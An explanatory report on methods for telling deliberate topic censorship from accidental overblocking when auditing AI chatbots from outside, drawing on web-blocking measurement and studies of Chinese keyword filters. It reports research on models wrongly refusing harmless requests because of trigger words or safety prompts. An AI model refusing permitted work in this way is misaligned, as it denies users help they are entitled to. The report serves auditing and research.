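# Telling Deliberate Censorship from Accidental Overblocking in Outside Audits of AI Systems

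## What an outside auditor can see, and the explanations to be told apart

A black-box audit tests a system from outside, using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers and journalists audit AI chatbots this way because the companies behind them seldom publish their rules, training data or filters. The auditor sends requests, records the responses and tries to work out what caused them. Auditors are largely interested in refusals, which are responses that decline the request. Refusals with two different causes can look the same from outside. Some come from deliberate topic suppression, a restriction that the system's makers intended to apply to a subject, whatever words people use for it. Others come from overblocking, in which a rule catches material that nobody meant it to catch.

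*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines five Chinese chatbot services. The authors' slides show how varied the replies to the request "Tell me about mass surveillance in China" can be. One reply is "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." An auditor who sees only that reply has at least seven explanations to choose from.

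The most ordinary explanation is a technical failure. The service may be overloaded, or the auditor may have used up a quota of free questions. Ablove and colleagues wrote their test software to repeat a question whenever the reply looked like a rate-limit message, and they found that some services' error messages were clearer than others.

A request can also be refused by chance, because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests received at least one decision that differed from the rest. Some of that variation is noise from the AI judge that labelled the replies, and harmless requests may behave differently, but a single refusal is still weak evidence for any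 explanation.

The model may also not know the answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, and some of the refusals they counted were statements that the model had no information. A model from the French company Mistral gave such a reply about "Clara Petei", a misspelling of Clara Petacci. Such a reply does not always rule out deliberate censorship, though, because models that lack a fact often invent one. The study classed 8.8 percent of the responses as hallucinations and only 3.3 percent as refusals. If a model declines to answer about someone when it would usually invent something, it may be unusually cautious about that person.

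A fourth explanation is a keyword filter, which blocks text containing a listed word or combination of words, regardless of meaning. Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, point out that keyword moderation does not distinguish using a word from mentioning it, so it can remove a post that quotes an insult to object to it. A fifth explanation is a general safety policy under which the model declines whatever resembles a request for help with spying, even though the company has no view about China.

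Another possible explanation is the text the model learned from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on building a multilingual model, describes how Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view on certain topics, which leaves the Russian-language web one-sided. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts state media's share of web data at up to 17.8 percent for Uyghur. Such data would probably produce slanted answers more often than refusals. However, Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese characters, the script used on the mainland, but not when asked in Traditional characters. This could have happened without anyone at those companies deciding that it should.

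The last possible explanation is deliberate topic suppression, which is hard to identify from the wording of a refusal. When Noels and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, it apologised and used the stock language of a safety refusal, describing itself as an assistant made to be "helpful and harmless".

### The layers of a chatbot service

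Similarly worded refusals can come from different parts of a chatbot, because most of its parts can stop a request. The central part is a large language model, a program that generates text one piece at a time. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, then on examples of instructions and good responses. The last step is reinforcement learning, which rewards the behaviour the company prefers and teaches the model, among other things, to decline dangerous requests.

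The company builds a service around the model. It puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. It may let the model search the web. It may also run filters, separate from the model, that check the user's request and the model's answer. An input block stops the request before the model generates an answer, and an output block stops the answer. Ablove and colleagues explain that Chinese companies would want filters as well as training because users can talk a trained model out of its refusals, and Chinese law requires something more dependable.

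A system prompt alone can cause wrongful refusals, without any filter. *XSTest* (2023), a test of harmless questions that contain alarming words, compared two models with and without a system prompt that stressed safety. Both models refused more of the harmless questions with the prompt.

The refusals read alike partly because much of the training material is formulaic. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) examined safety data in which most responses to harmful requests consist of a stock apology followed by a reason. A model trained on such data produces sentences much like those a company would write for its filter.

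Noels and colleagues sort refusals into three kinds to infer what caused them. An "error" refusal is an error message returned in place of an answer. A "canned" refusal is a text repeated word for word in response to many different questions. All other refusals are "generated". They assume that errors and canned texts come from filters and that generated refusals come from the model's training. This is a sensible working rule, but a model that has learned a stock apology may also repeat it exactly, and the researchers choose how many repetitions make a refusal "canned". Reading the hidden traffic between browser and server can sometimes show where a block occurs.

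Because filters are part of the service rather than the model, results also depend on which website, programming interface or intermediary the auditor uses to reach the model. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that the same model can behave differently through a company's interface than as a downloaded copy, and differently in English than in Chinese. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, leaves open whether the restrictions it found come from training data, later training or filters, and warns that anyone who builds on the freely available model may inherit them. Developers would not inherit a restriction applied only by the company's own filter.

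Not every restriction shows up as a refusal. A deflection withholds the requested help without openly refusing, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes models that never refuse but heavily steer their answers. An audit that counts only refusals would find no restrictions in those models.

### Restriction, trigger and reason

In most arguments about chatbot censorship, people conflate three questions: whether there is a restriction, what triggers it, and why it exists. An auditor can answer one without knowing the answers to the others.

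After protests in the Chinese city of Jiangyou, staff at the research group China Media Project typed "Jiangyou police", in Chinese, into several chatbots. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 replied at once that they could not answer related questions. DeepSeek's R1 began to write about the protests, and then the whole answer vanished.

A restriction seems hard to doubt, at least at DeepSeek, where the model had plainly been able to answer. The trigger is less clear. The phrase does not mention a protest, so GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2 may have reacted to the words alone, or some component may have identified the subject they refer to. At DeepSeek, the request got through but the answer was removed. The protests are the obvious guess for the reason, but nothing on the screen confirms it.

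A resident of Jiangyou who has lost a wallet and wants the police station's number might type the same phrase and get the same refusal. If the rule is meant to keep people from reading about the protests, this refusal is an accidental effect of a deliberate rule. If its makers wanted to block everything about the Jiangyou police for a month, the refusal is intended. Calling a refusal overblocking is therefore as much a claim about intention as calling it censorship, and an auditor cannot determine either directly from a response.

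Legal scholars call one common cause of such accidents collateral censorship, a term that Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, credits to the lawyer Michael Meyerson. In Balkin's account, the state threatens to punish a company unless it blocks what other people say. The company then blocks more than it has to, because turning away a few speakers costs it almost nothing, while repeated liability for other people's words could ruin the business.

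*Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) gives the example of a message board that is liable for defamation. Its operator removes anything that might be defamatory, so a true report of corporate wrongdoing is removed along with an invented rumour. According to Wu, the special harm is that the operator suppresses more speech than the original speakers would have withheld themselves, because it bears legal risk for the speech but gets little of the benefit.

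The concept does not fit chatbots perfectly, because Balkin sets aside cases in which the company and the speaker belong to the same firm, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own product. But the incentive is still lopsided, since a company may lose a great deal if a forbidden answer gets out and loses little if a user goes without an answer.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found a political pattern in refusals by Chinese-developed models but could not determine the reason. Three explanations remain possible: this kind of caution by developers working under unclear rules, spillover from safety training on neighbouring harms, and the make-up of the training data. If the reason is caution, the distinction between "deliberate" and "accidental" partly breaks down, because the state wanted certain subjects restricted and the company chose a wide margin, but nobody chose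 to block the particular harmless question that fell inside it. Noels and colleagues concede that intention is often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" without requiring intent.

### The word and the subject

The trigger is the easiest of the three to test. An auditor who suspects a restriction on the Jiangyou protests can write four kinds of request, with the sensitive phrase present or absent and the sensitive subject present or absent. "Why did people protest against the Jiangyou police?" has both. "Translate into English: the Jiangyou police station is next to the library" has only the phrase. "Why did people protest in the city where the poet Li Bai grew up?" has only the subject, since that city is Jiangyou. "Translate into English: the Leshan fire station is next to the library" has neither.

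The two translation requests form a minimal pair, meaning they are identical except for the feature under test. The Leshan request also serves as a control, a comparison that should be unaffected if the suspected restriction is the cause. Taken alone, each of the seven explanations predicts the following.

| Explanation | Word and subject | Word only | Subject only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
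| Technical failure | Fails now and then | Fails now and then | Fails now and then | Fails now and then |
| Chance variation | Varies on repetition | Varies on repetition | Varies on repetition | Varies on repetition |
| Ignorance | "I don't know" | Answered | "I don't know" | Answered |
| Keyword filter on the request | Refused | Refused | Answered | Answered |
| General safety policy | Refused if it looks dangerous | Refused if the word is alarming | Refused if it looks dangerous | Answered |
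| Censored training data | Slanted or evasive | Answered | Slanted or evasive | Answered |
| Deliberate topic suppression | Refused | Answered | Refused | Answered |

Auditors have to count deflections as refusals. When *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* reclassified deflections as failures to comply, the gap between domestic Chinese subjects and others grew.

Several rows are hard to tell apart. Ignorance and topic suppression differ only in the content of the reply, which can be misleading, so the auditor also needs questions about equally obscure subjects that nobody would want to suppress. An output filter makes the keyword row unreliable too, because a good answer to the Li Bai question would probably name the Jiangyou police, and the filter would then catch it. A refusal of that question doesn't rule out a word list unless the auditor asked for an answer that doesn't need the word,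 such as a yes or no.

Keyword filters and safety training are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because training can make a model refuse requests containing a particular word even when no list of banned words exists. Kim and Kim trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. In another experiment, they trained on 256 harmful requests and added a stock refusal to only about 51 of the responses, those whose requests contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88 to 72 percent, while compliance with questions about "steal" and "drug" did not change. The result for "money" is weaker, because compliance fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42 percent in every version that targeted a different word.

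*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested finished models. The study took 20 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and added a single word to the end, drawn from ten to which the model was especially sensitive. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the word may change the meaning of a request for the model even when the auditor thinks it doesn't. The refusal rate gives some help in telling a filter list from an effect of training. A filter list should stop almost every request that contains the word, while an intermediate refusal rate looks more like training.

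Innocent phrasing can also trigger refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces wrongful refusals to the harmless wording in harmful training examples. Zhang and colleagues found that deleting phrases such as "what steps" from harmless requests lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points across eight models, though the change in one model could be noise. An auditor therefore needs placebo requests, which are harmless but phrased like the sensitive one, to test whether the phrasing alone causes the refusal.

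*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) includes a related comparison between requests that are similar in form but concern different countries. The Chinese model Qwen 2.5 32B refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums to boost Taiwan's claims to sovereignty, but it helped with challenging the authority of the European Union on behalf of France. A general policy against political troublemaking should have blocked both requests. However, the requests also differ in wording, since one uses "undermine" and the other "challenge", and the experiments on single words make that difference hard to dismiss.

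### What eight refusals out of ten are worth

Results from such a test can look overwhelming. As a purely hypothetical case, let an auditor write ten harmless requests that contain the suspect word, and let the service refuse eight. Assume that a keyword filter would refuse any such request with probability 0.9, and that topic suppression, which ought to leave harmless requests alone, would refuse it with probability 0.1. If the ten outcomes are independent, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one explanation predicts the result than the other, is

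(0.9⁸ × 0.1²) / (0.1⁸ × 0.9²) = 9⁸ / 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441.

(There are 45 ways to choose which eight fail, but this number is the same under both explanations, so it cancels.) To update a belief, an auditor multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. An auditor who had thought topic suppression a thousand times more likely than a filter would now favour the filter by about 531 to 1.

That is far too strong, because the ten outcomes are not independent. One person wrote the requests, probably from one template, in one language and on one afternoon. If a component that detects the forbidden subject misclassifies one translation exercise as a political question, it will probably misclassify the next one too. Suppose the ten requests are really five pairs, and both requests in a pair always get the same outcome. Then the auditor has seen four refusals and one answer, and the ratio shrinks to 9³, or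 729. Repeating a request does not solve this problem. In Larsen's most detailed test of a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, 68 percent of the requests received the same decision in all twenty runs, so for most of them the later runs added almost no information.

The assumed probabilities matter just as much. If imprecise topic suppression refuses half of all harmless requests containing the word, the ratio falls to about 4.4, even with ten independent outcomes. The calculation also compares only two explanations. If safety training had made the word a strong trigger, the model might also refuse nine requests in ten, and an auditor could not use these results to distinguish that training from a filter.

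This arithmetic can't identify the reason for the restriction. A company might use a word list to suppress a subject deliberately, or it might block the subject by accident because it bought a list of offensive terms and never read it. In both cases the system refuses the harmless requests with probability 0.9, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1. It would still be 1 after a thousand more requests of the same kind.

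## Blocked websites: how network measurement separates filtering from failure

Researchers who measure website blocking have worked on this kind of ambiguity for much longer than chatbot auditors have. A page may fail to load because a government ordered internet providers to block it, because the site's server is down, or because the user's connection is poor. The largest open collection of blocking measurements comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit whose volunteers run its testing software, OONI Probe, on their own devices. According to OONI's *Measuring Internet Censorship* (May 2026), these volunteers have contributed more than 3 billion measurements since 2012.

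### Two attempts to reach the same site

A computer loads a website in several steps. It looks up the site's numerical address in a directory service, the Domain Name System (DNS), connects to that address, sets up encryption if the site uses it, and requests the page. An internet provider can interfere at any of these steps, so OONI Probe tests each one. It first identifies which DNS server the volunteer's device uses, because a false address may come from the local provider or from another company's server. Then it goes through these steps itself. A control server on an uncensored network tries to reach the same site, and OONI's software compares the results.

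OONI sorts each measurement into one of four categories. If the results match and the page loads, OONI marks the site as accessible ("OK"). If they differ in a way that suggests blocking, the result is an "anomaly". If the response contains a known sign of blocking, the result is "confirmed". If the test broke down, for example because the control server was unreachable, the result is "failed".

In a DNS anomaly, the lookup fails unexpectedly on the user's network or returns an address that doesn't match the one the control server gets. In a TCP/IP anomaly, the user's device cannot connect to the site but the control server can. In an HTTP anomaly, the request for the page fails only on the user's network, or a different page comes back. OONI counts two pages as different if their status codes differ, or if their lengths, header names and titles all differ.

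All of these can happen without blocking. Large websites direct each user to a nearby server, so two DNS lookups can return different addresses even if nobody tampered with either. Many sites show different content in different countries, and an unreliable server may fail for the volunteer a moment before it works for the control. So OONI doesn't treat an anomaly as a confirmed block, and it advises researchers to look for the same error across many measurements on the same network.

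An anomaly can still be good evidence, depending on its type. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) checks OONI's anomalies against China's national firewall. The firewall's DNS filter blocked 429 of the 457 domains with DNS anomalies in Beijing and 422 of the 461 in Shanghai. Most of the domains with TCP/IP anomalies were not on the firewall's domain lists, and further tests suggested that the firewall was blocking their servers' IP addresses. Many unrelated sites can share one address, so even a real block doesn't show which site the censor meant to block.

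### What a block page adds

OONI automatically confirms a block only when it recognises a fingerprint, which is a known block page or a DNS answer that points to an address associated with censorship. In March 2023, for example, a lookup of Instagram's address on an Iranian network returned an address that hosts Iran's block page. A page telling the user that access is forbidden has very few possible causes, unlike a dropped connection. Block pages often cite a law, so they are also one of the few observations that give evidence of why a site is restricted.

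Even a confirmed block can be misinterpreted. A volunteer in Australia got a "confirmed" result for the BBC because the device was using a Russian DNS server, so the block was real but did not originate in Australia. In India, OONI found a block page for a news site that had closed and whose domain was for sale. OONI infers that the blocking order may have dated from years earlier and that nobody had reviewed it. Someone presumably had a reason for the block originally, but the measurement cannot show whether anyone still does.

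The page may also have come from someone other than the censor. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes warning pages that two Chinese cloud companies, Aliyun and QCloud, returned for tens of millions of domain names. At QCloud, even example.com, a harmless placeholder domain, triggered the warning. The companies were enforcing a rule that sites hosted in China must register with the government, and the paper concludes that this shouldn't count as censorship by the national firewall. A researcher who tested only dissident sites might have concluded that the companies were targeting dissidents.

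Block pages are also becoming less common. OONI's 2026 statement explains that governments increasingly disrupt encrypted connections while they are being set up, which leaves the user with a generic connection error. OONI's current software therefore estimates for each measurement whether the site is "blocked", "down" or "OK". Under OONI's *Ontology*, a connection that fails when there is no control result scores 0.5 for "blocked" and 0.5 for "down". OONI's *User guide* warns that these scores are uncalibrated expert judgement, although they look like probabilities. A score of 0.9 means that whoever wrote the rule considered the evidence strong. For the public, OONI plans to replace the scores with labels, including "Not enough data" and "Not working, cause unclear".

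### Errors that hide blocks, and errors that imitate them

In 2022, OONI examined by hand 300 failed measurements from India, Pakistan and Indonesia and judged that 69 percent were almost certainly censorship. OONI's own documentation had once advised researchers to discard failed measurements. Half of the Pakistani failures probably came from equipment that inserted a block page so badly formed that OONI Probe couldn't read it. The sample covers only three countries and mostly three days in June, so the 69 percent can't be generalized to all failed measurements. Chatbot auditors may lose evidence of censorship in the same way, because they often discard error messages or repeat a question until the error goes away.

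The opposite mistake happened with the messaging app Signal. After Signal replaced the certificate that its app uses to verify its servers, older versions of OONI Probe reported valid certificates as invalid. OONI's rules treat an invalid certificate as strong evidence of blocking. The control server reached Signal without trouble, which made the volunteers' failed tests look even more like censorship. OONI now recommends checking what the failures have in common. If they occur on many unrelated networks but only with old versions of the software, the software is at fault. The network is the likelier cause if they occur with every version but on a single network.

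Censored Planet, a platform built by researchers at the University of Michigan, has had to remove false positives on a much larger scale. It needs no volunteers because it sends test traffic from outside to servers in 221 countries and territories and infers from the responses whether something along the route interfered. One method uses servers that send back whatever they receive. The researchers send such a server a harmless message, then a message containing the name of a sensitive website, then another harmless one. If only the sensitive message fails to come back over several trials, something on the route probably reacted to the name.

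Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues (2020), in *Censored Planet*, report 21.8 billion measurements between August 2018 and March 2020. They discarded 1.2 billion because of technical problems and flagged about 1.5 billion as blocked. They then removed about 500 million of the flagged results, roughly a third, because they were false positives, even though every method already included control measurements.

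Automated bot checks were one source of these errors. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, often tests whether a visitor is human. When it tests a measurement program, the response no longer matches the control, so the comparison registers a block even though nobody has restricted the site's subject.

To find such cases, the researchers sorted the responses into clusters, first grouping web pages with identical code. Some pages change slightly each time they load, so the researchers grouped those with an image-clustering algorithm. They labelled each cluster by hand and accepted a page as a block page only if its text clearly announced a block. Besides the clusters from earlier work, they formed 457 new ones, of which 308 were block pages and 149 were potential false positives.

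Clustering makes manual checking feasible because labeling one cluster can classify a huge number of measurements, but it only works on responses that contain a page. Sundara Raman and colleagues counted all abrupt disconnections and timeouts as real blocking, reasoning that control measurements had confirmed them. Censored Planet therefore requires less evidence to call blocking "confirmed" than OONI, which would call most of these cases anomalies.

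### Sites blocked for part of their name

Repeated tests and controls can show that a block exists, but finding what triggers it takes a different kind of experiment. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021), in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*, ran one on China's DNS filter with a system called GFWatch. When a user asks for the address of a forbidden site, the firewall sends back a false address, which usually arrives before the real one. It does this even for requests from abroad, so the researchers could send requests from the United States to two of their own machines in China. Neither machine offered DNS service, so any answer had to come from the firewall, and a site's outage could not be mistaken for a block. They tested each domain at least three times a day because packets get lost and the firewall sometimes fails under heavy load.

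"How Great is the Great Firewall? Measuring China's DNS Censorship" reports that 311,000 of the 534 million domains tested between April and December 2020 triggered China's DNS filter. One was mentorproject.org. It is unrelated to the Tor Project, which makes software for getting around censorship, but its name ends in "torproject.org".

To find out what each rule matched, the researchers added random characters to the blocked names, with and without a dot in between. The table groups the rules by result, with "xk4" standing for the random characters. Each count is the number of "base domains", the shortest names that trigger the filter.

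| Altered name that still triggers the filter | What the rule matches | Base domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the exact name | 11,800 |
| xk4.torproject.org | The site and its subdomains | 113,800 |
| xk4torproject.org | Any name that ends in the string | 10,900 |
| xk4torproject.orgxk4 or xk4.torproject.orgxk4 | Names with further characters after the string | About 2,100 |

A subdomain belongs to the same site, so blocking it is presumably intended. But a name like xk4torproject.org is made up, so nobody can have put it on a blocklist. If it triggers the filter, the filter must be matching the string torproject.org inside it. The researchers could then treat torproject.org as the rule's intended target and the blocking of mentorproject.org as accidental.

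Hoang and colleagues classed 41,000 of the 311,000 censored domains as innocuous. Three base domains, 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, accounted for 15,000 of those 41,000.

The figure counts a domain as innocuous if its name contains a base domain without being one of its subdomains, whatever the site publishes. A gambling site with a name ending in 919.com would count as innocuous even if the censors would have blocked it anyway. The figure also overstates the practical harm, because only 25,600 of these domains had any DNS record, and some of those may have had no working website. Hoang and Feamster later wrote of 41,000 "websites", but the original count is of domain names.

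Hoang and colleagues were not certain that the overblocking was accidental. It had lasted for months, so they believed the firewall's operators must have known about its effects. However, when GFWatch's successor tested the firewall between February 2022 and September 2023, Hoang and Feamster found that the operators had largely fixed the problem. The fix is fairly good evidence that the operators had never wanted to block mentorproject.org, although they may have tolerated it. It also suggests that persistence is weak evidence of intent, since this overblocking persisted even though it was probably a mistake.

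The method explains only accidental blocking caused by text matching. The firewall also blocked cs.colorado.edu, a university computer science department's domain, but not the university's main domain. This puzzled the researchers, and no similar-looking name accounted for it. For sites that share an address with a blocked site, OONI recommends checking whether unrelated domains at that address became unreachable at the same moment. It has decided not to automate this judgement, because separating targeted from collateral blocking is partly a claim about intent and a person needs to investigate it.

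### From web pages to chatbot answers

OONI's comparison works because a website normally has a correct page to compare against. A chatbot has no such reference, and its wording can change every time, so a test that compared wording would flag almost any two honest answers to the same question. OONI warns that even on the web, comparing pages is particularly prone to false positives, because many sites vary their content by country.

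Censored Planet's echo test is a better model for chatbot audits, because it compares how one server treats a sensitive message and a harmless one. An auditor can do the same with two requests that differ only in the sensitive detail, comparing how often the chatbot refuses each and ignoring differences in how its replies are worded. This takes more repetition than testing a website, where one successful load shows that the site was reachable from that network at that moment. If a chatbot answers twenty times without refusing, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Assuming the runs are independent, a chatbot with that rate would answer all twenty about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

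OONI tests websites on several networks, and auditors of AI systems can similarly test through several accounts, countries and access routes. If a refusal appears only through one intermediary, that intermediary may have added the restriction. Auditors also need to count independent sources. OONI points out that 42 measurements may all come from one device, and a thousand chatbot requests from one account have the same weakness.

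The fingerprinting method partly carries over to chatbots. An auditor can cluster the replies, read a few from each cluster and set aside login prompts and rate-limit notices, which are the chatbot equivalent of Cloudflare's bot checks. But a stock refusal is less conclusive than a block page because it may come from the model itself rather than a separate filter, while an ordinary news site has no reason to send Iran's block page.

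The random characters in GFWatch's tests are the hardest part to copy in an audit of a language model. A DNS filter only matches strings, so adding characters affects only whether the filter finds a match. A language model may treat added text as part of the request, as Zhang and colleagues found with single words. The approach suits simpler systems better. Researchers have found trigger words on Chinese search engines and email services by changing the text and observing what was still blocked, and wrong matches also revealed a keyword filter at Amazon.

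## Chinese search engines and email: finding the words that trigger a block

In 2022, Xi Jinping and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had a heated exchange in public. Afterwards, the journalist Wenhao Ma noticed that Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, was restricting searches for "Trudeau", "little potato" (a Chinese nickname for him) and the English word "potato". Weibo restricted "potato" because it contains "pot", a slang term for marijuana, not because of any connection to Trudeau.

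Knockel, Kato and Dirks (2023) use this case in *Missing Links* to explain why they look for the exact trigger of every block. They work at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Their study found more than 60,000 censorship rules on eight platforms. Three are search engines: Baidu, Sogou and the Chinese version of Microsoft's Bing. The others are Weibo, the video sites Bilibili and Douyin, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao and the online shop Jingdong.

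### Telling a blocked search from an empty one

A search may return nothing because the platform suppressed the results or because there were none. Weibo displays a notice when it blocks a search, and Bilibili sends an error code that ordinary users never see. For platforms that give no such signal, Knockel and colleagues wrote searches that should always find something. On Bing, they searched for pages containing either "microsoft" or the text being tested. Pages containing "microsoft" exist, so an empty result means that text triggered a block.

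Researchers searched Baidu Zhidao for posts containing "the" but not the suspect text. The site blocked these searches too, even though they excluded the forbidden material. This is good evidence of a keyword filter, because a system that took the exclusion into account would have had little reason to block them.

Many blocks still leave some results on the page. The study uses "hard censorship" for withholding all results and "soft censorship" for showing only results from approved sources. On the search engines, these sources are mostly state-approved news sites and government pages, and on Weibo they are verified accounts. To detect soft censorship on Baidu, for example, the researchers compared a general search with one limited to microsoft.com, which was unlikely to be on an approved list. If the general search found pages and the limited one found none, Baidu was filtering by source.

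Soft censorship limits search results to approved sources. Like a chatbot's deflection, it is easy to miss because the user still gets results. It is better evidence of intent than an empty page, since someone had to choose the approved sources. In one test of 326 sites, Bing allowed the same 92 for every restricted name. But a platform applies its approved list to any search that triggers the rule, even by accident, as when Weibo restricted searches for "potato" to approved sources.

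Bot checks were a problem here, as they were for Censored Planet. Baidu and Sogou began to show captchas. The researchers solved Baidu's by hand once a day for each browser session and restarted the browser when Sogou showed one. Douyin eventually returned nothing for any search, sensitive or not, even after the researchers had solved its captchas, so they stopped testing it early.

Some platforms also returned inconsistent results, perhaps because their servers held slightly different blocklists. The researchers therefore tested each suspected trigger twice more over about three hours. If a retest produced a shorter trigger, they started again with that one, and if the retest differed in any other way, they discarded the result.

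### Reducing a text to its trigger

Once a text is blocked, a program cuts pieces off it and checks whether the rest still triggers the block. For "potato", the steps would look roughly like this:

| Search | Restricted? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| potato | Yes | The trigger is somewhere in these six letters |
| pot | Yes | The last three letters are unnecessary |
| p | No | The trigger needs more than the first letter |
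| po | No | The trigger ends with the "t" |
| ot | No | The trigger begins with the "p" |

Many rules require several keywords at once. After the former premier Li Keqiang died, for instance, Sogou soft-censored searches that contained both "Keqiang" and "cause of death". Given the text "Keqiang's family has not announced the cause of death", the program first finds the keyword nearest the end, "cause of death", and tests it alone. That doesn't trigger the block, so the program searches the earlier part of the sentence and finds "Keqiang". The two keywords together trigger the block without the rest of the sentence, so the program stops.

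Halving the text finds the words that trigger a block much faster than removing one character at a time. Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, report that their halving method needs about a tenth as many messages as the earlier method. It also corrects that method's subtle flaws.

Knockel and colleagues describe the resulting triggers as exact, with no statistical inference involved, but that holds only if the platform matches listed words. On Bing, the program reported four hard-censored combinations that made almost no sense, such as the word "you" three times followed by an obscene phrase. The researchers suspect that Bing was using a classifier in these cases, a program trained to recognise a category of text, here pornography.

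In *Lost in Translation*, Ruo, Knockel and Reichert (2024) had the same experience with the translation service Youdao, where one supposed rule contained the word "screw" six times. They couldn't tell which of Youdao's rules came from a list and which from a classifier. Still, nobody would write such a rule by hand, so a nonsensical result like this suggests to an auditor that the system is reacting to the text as a whole.

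### What each test collection could find

In the first experiment, Knockel and colleagues tested the names of 18,863 people with widely read Wikipedia articles. They chose names because they could draw a list from Wikipedia that didn't depend on what they expected to be sensitive. At least one platform restricted 1,054 of the names. Most were politically sensitive, but many were restricted by rules aimed at something else. Weibo restricted the Hong Kong musician DoughBoy because his name contains "ghB", the name of a drug. It also restricted the violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", and Winnie-the-Pooh is commonly used to mock Xi.

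Douyin restricted slightly more names than Weibo for political reasons, but none by accident in this sample. Weibo's accidental restrictions therefore seem to come from how broadly it wrote its rules, not from suppressing the subject itself. Bing's single rule for Xi's surname was even broader. It blocked any search containing that character, including the name of the actress Xi Xue. Baidu had 559 soft-censorship rules containing the character, most of them much narrower. An auditor who only counted rules would conclude that Baidu restricted the subject far more, even though Bing's one rule blocked more searches.

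For the second experiment, the researchers combined 505,903 keywords from censorship lists that they and others had found in earlier products. This produced 60,774 different triggers, by far the most of any experiment, but it could find few that weren't related to entries on those lists. To find triggers the lists had missed, the third experiment tested headlines and summaries from the news. Starting in January 2023, a program collected articles every minute from 16 news feeds, in several languages and from outlets both friendly and hostile to Beijing. By April it had found 4,438 further triggers on Sogou alone. Testing news text can reveal rules about events too recent for any old list, but only if the feeds mention those events.

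### Words that cancel a block

*Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China* (Knockel and Ruan, 2021) applied the reduction method to QQMail, Tencent's email service and the most popular one in China. The researchers sent messages to addresses that didn't exist. QQMail's server replied "Mail content denied" if a message contained forbidden text and otherwise reported that the mailbox was unavailable, so they could test the filter without anyone receiving the emails.

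The researchers found 173 keyword combinations that trigger a block and 43 that cancel one. Each cancelling combination worked only against particular rules, and the number that worked against a given blocked combination ranged from 0 to 38. To check that ordinary users would get the same results, the researchers sent messages from a real QQMail account. All 20 messages with a blocked combination failed, and all 20 that also contained a matching cancelling combination arrived.

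Many of QQMail's exceptions are as politically sensitive as the text they release, and the researchers found no pattern in which exceptions belonged to which rules. The exceptions therefore don't look like an attempt to spare harmless messages, as adding an exception for "potato" to a rule against "pot" would be. The researchers considered whether Tencent was deliberately letting sensitive messages through to watch the senders, whether its developers had made a mistake, and whether a more complicated system produced the results, but they found none of these explanations convincing.

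An auditor therefore can't take exceptions as evidence that a company tried to limit overblocking. A harmless message that gets through also doesn't show that the filter processed its meaning, since another word in the message may have cancelled the block. Auditors can reduce the risk of misreading such a result by testing the suspect word in several differently worded sentences.

Exceptions can also spoil the reduction. When the program cuts off part of a text, it may remove a word that was cancelling a second rule, which activates that rule halfway through the search. The result may then include words that neither rule needs. Knockel and Ruan dealt with this by rerunning the program on its own output until the result stopped changing.

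### Subjects, spellings and stated purposes

A large collection of triggers is better evidence of purpose than any single one. Knockel and colleagues estimate that 1,332 of the hard-censorship rules they found on Baidu concern Xi or his family. Many are misspellings, nicknames or characters that look or sound like those in his name. Somebody who keeps adding new ways to refer to the same man is evidently using the keyword filter to suppress a topic deliberately.

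The subjects of blocked content can also cast doubt on a company's explanation. When Knockel and Ruan reported a security flaw in QQMail's filter to Tencent, the company described an "anti-spam strategy" in its reply. But none of the 173 blocked combinations concerned spam, phishing, gambling or pornography, although the researchers' test material contained plenty of such content. Nearly all were political. Two were insults to Tencent's founder, which the researchers thought were blocked to protect the company's reputation.

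Jingdong blocked "Dog East", a satirical version of its own name, which it could have done without a state order. Commercial rules like this one are a reason not to infer a rule's purpose from the others on the same list.

### Rules that follow the news

The timing of a rule can be evidence of why it exists. Citizen Lab's *Chinese Censorship Following the Death of Li Keqiang* (2023) covers the rules that the continuing news experiment found in the few days after Li died on October 27, 2023. Weibo soft-censored the name of Shuguang Hospital in Shanghai, where Li had reportedly died. Sogou restricted the hospital's name only in combination with "Keqiang". Neither company had an obvious reason to restrict the hospital's name before Li's death.

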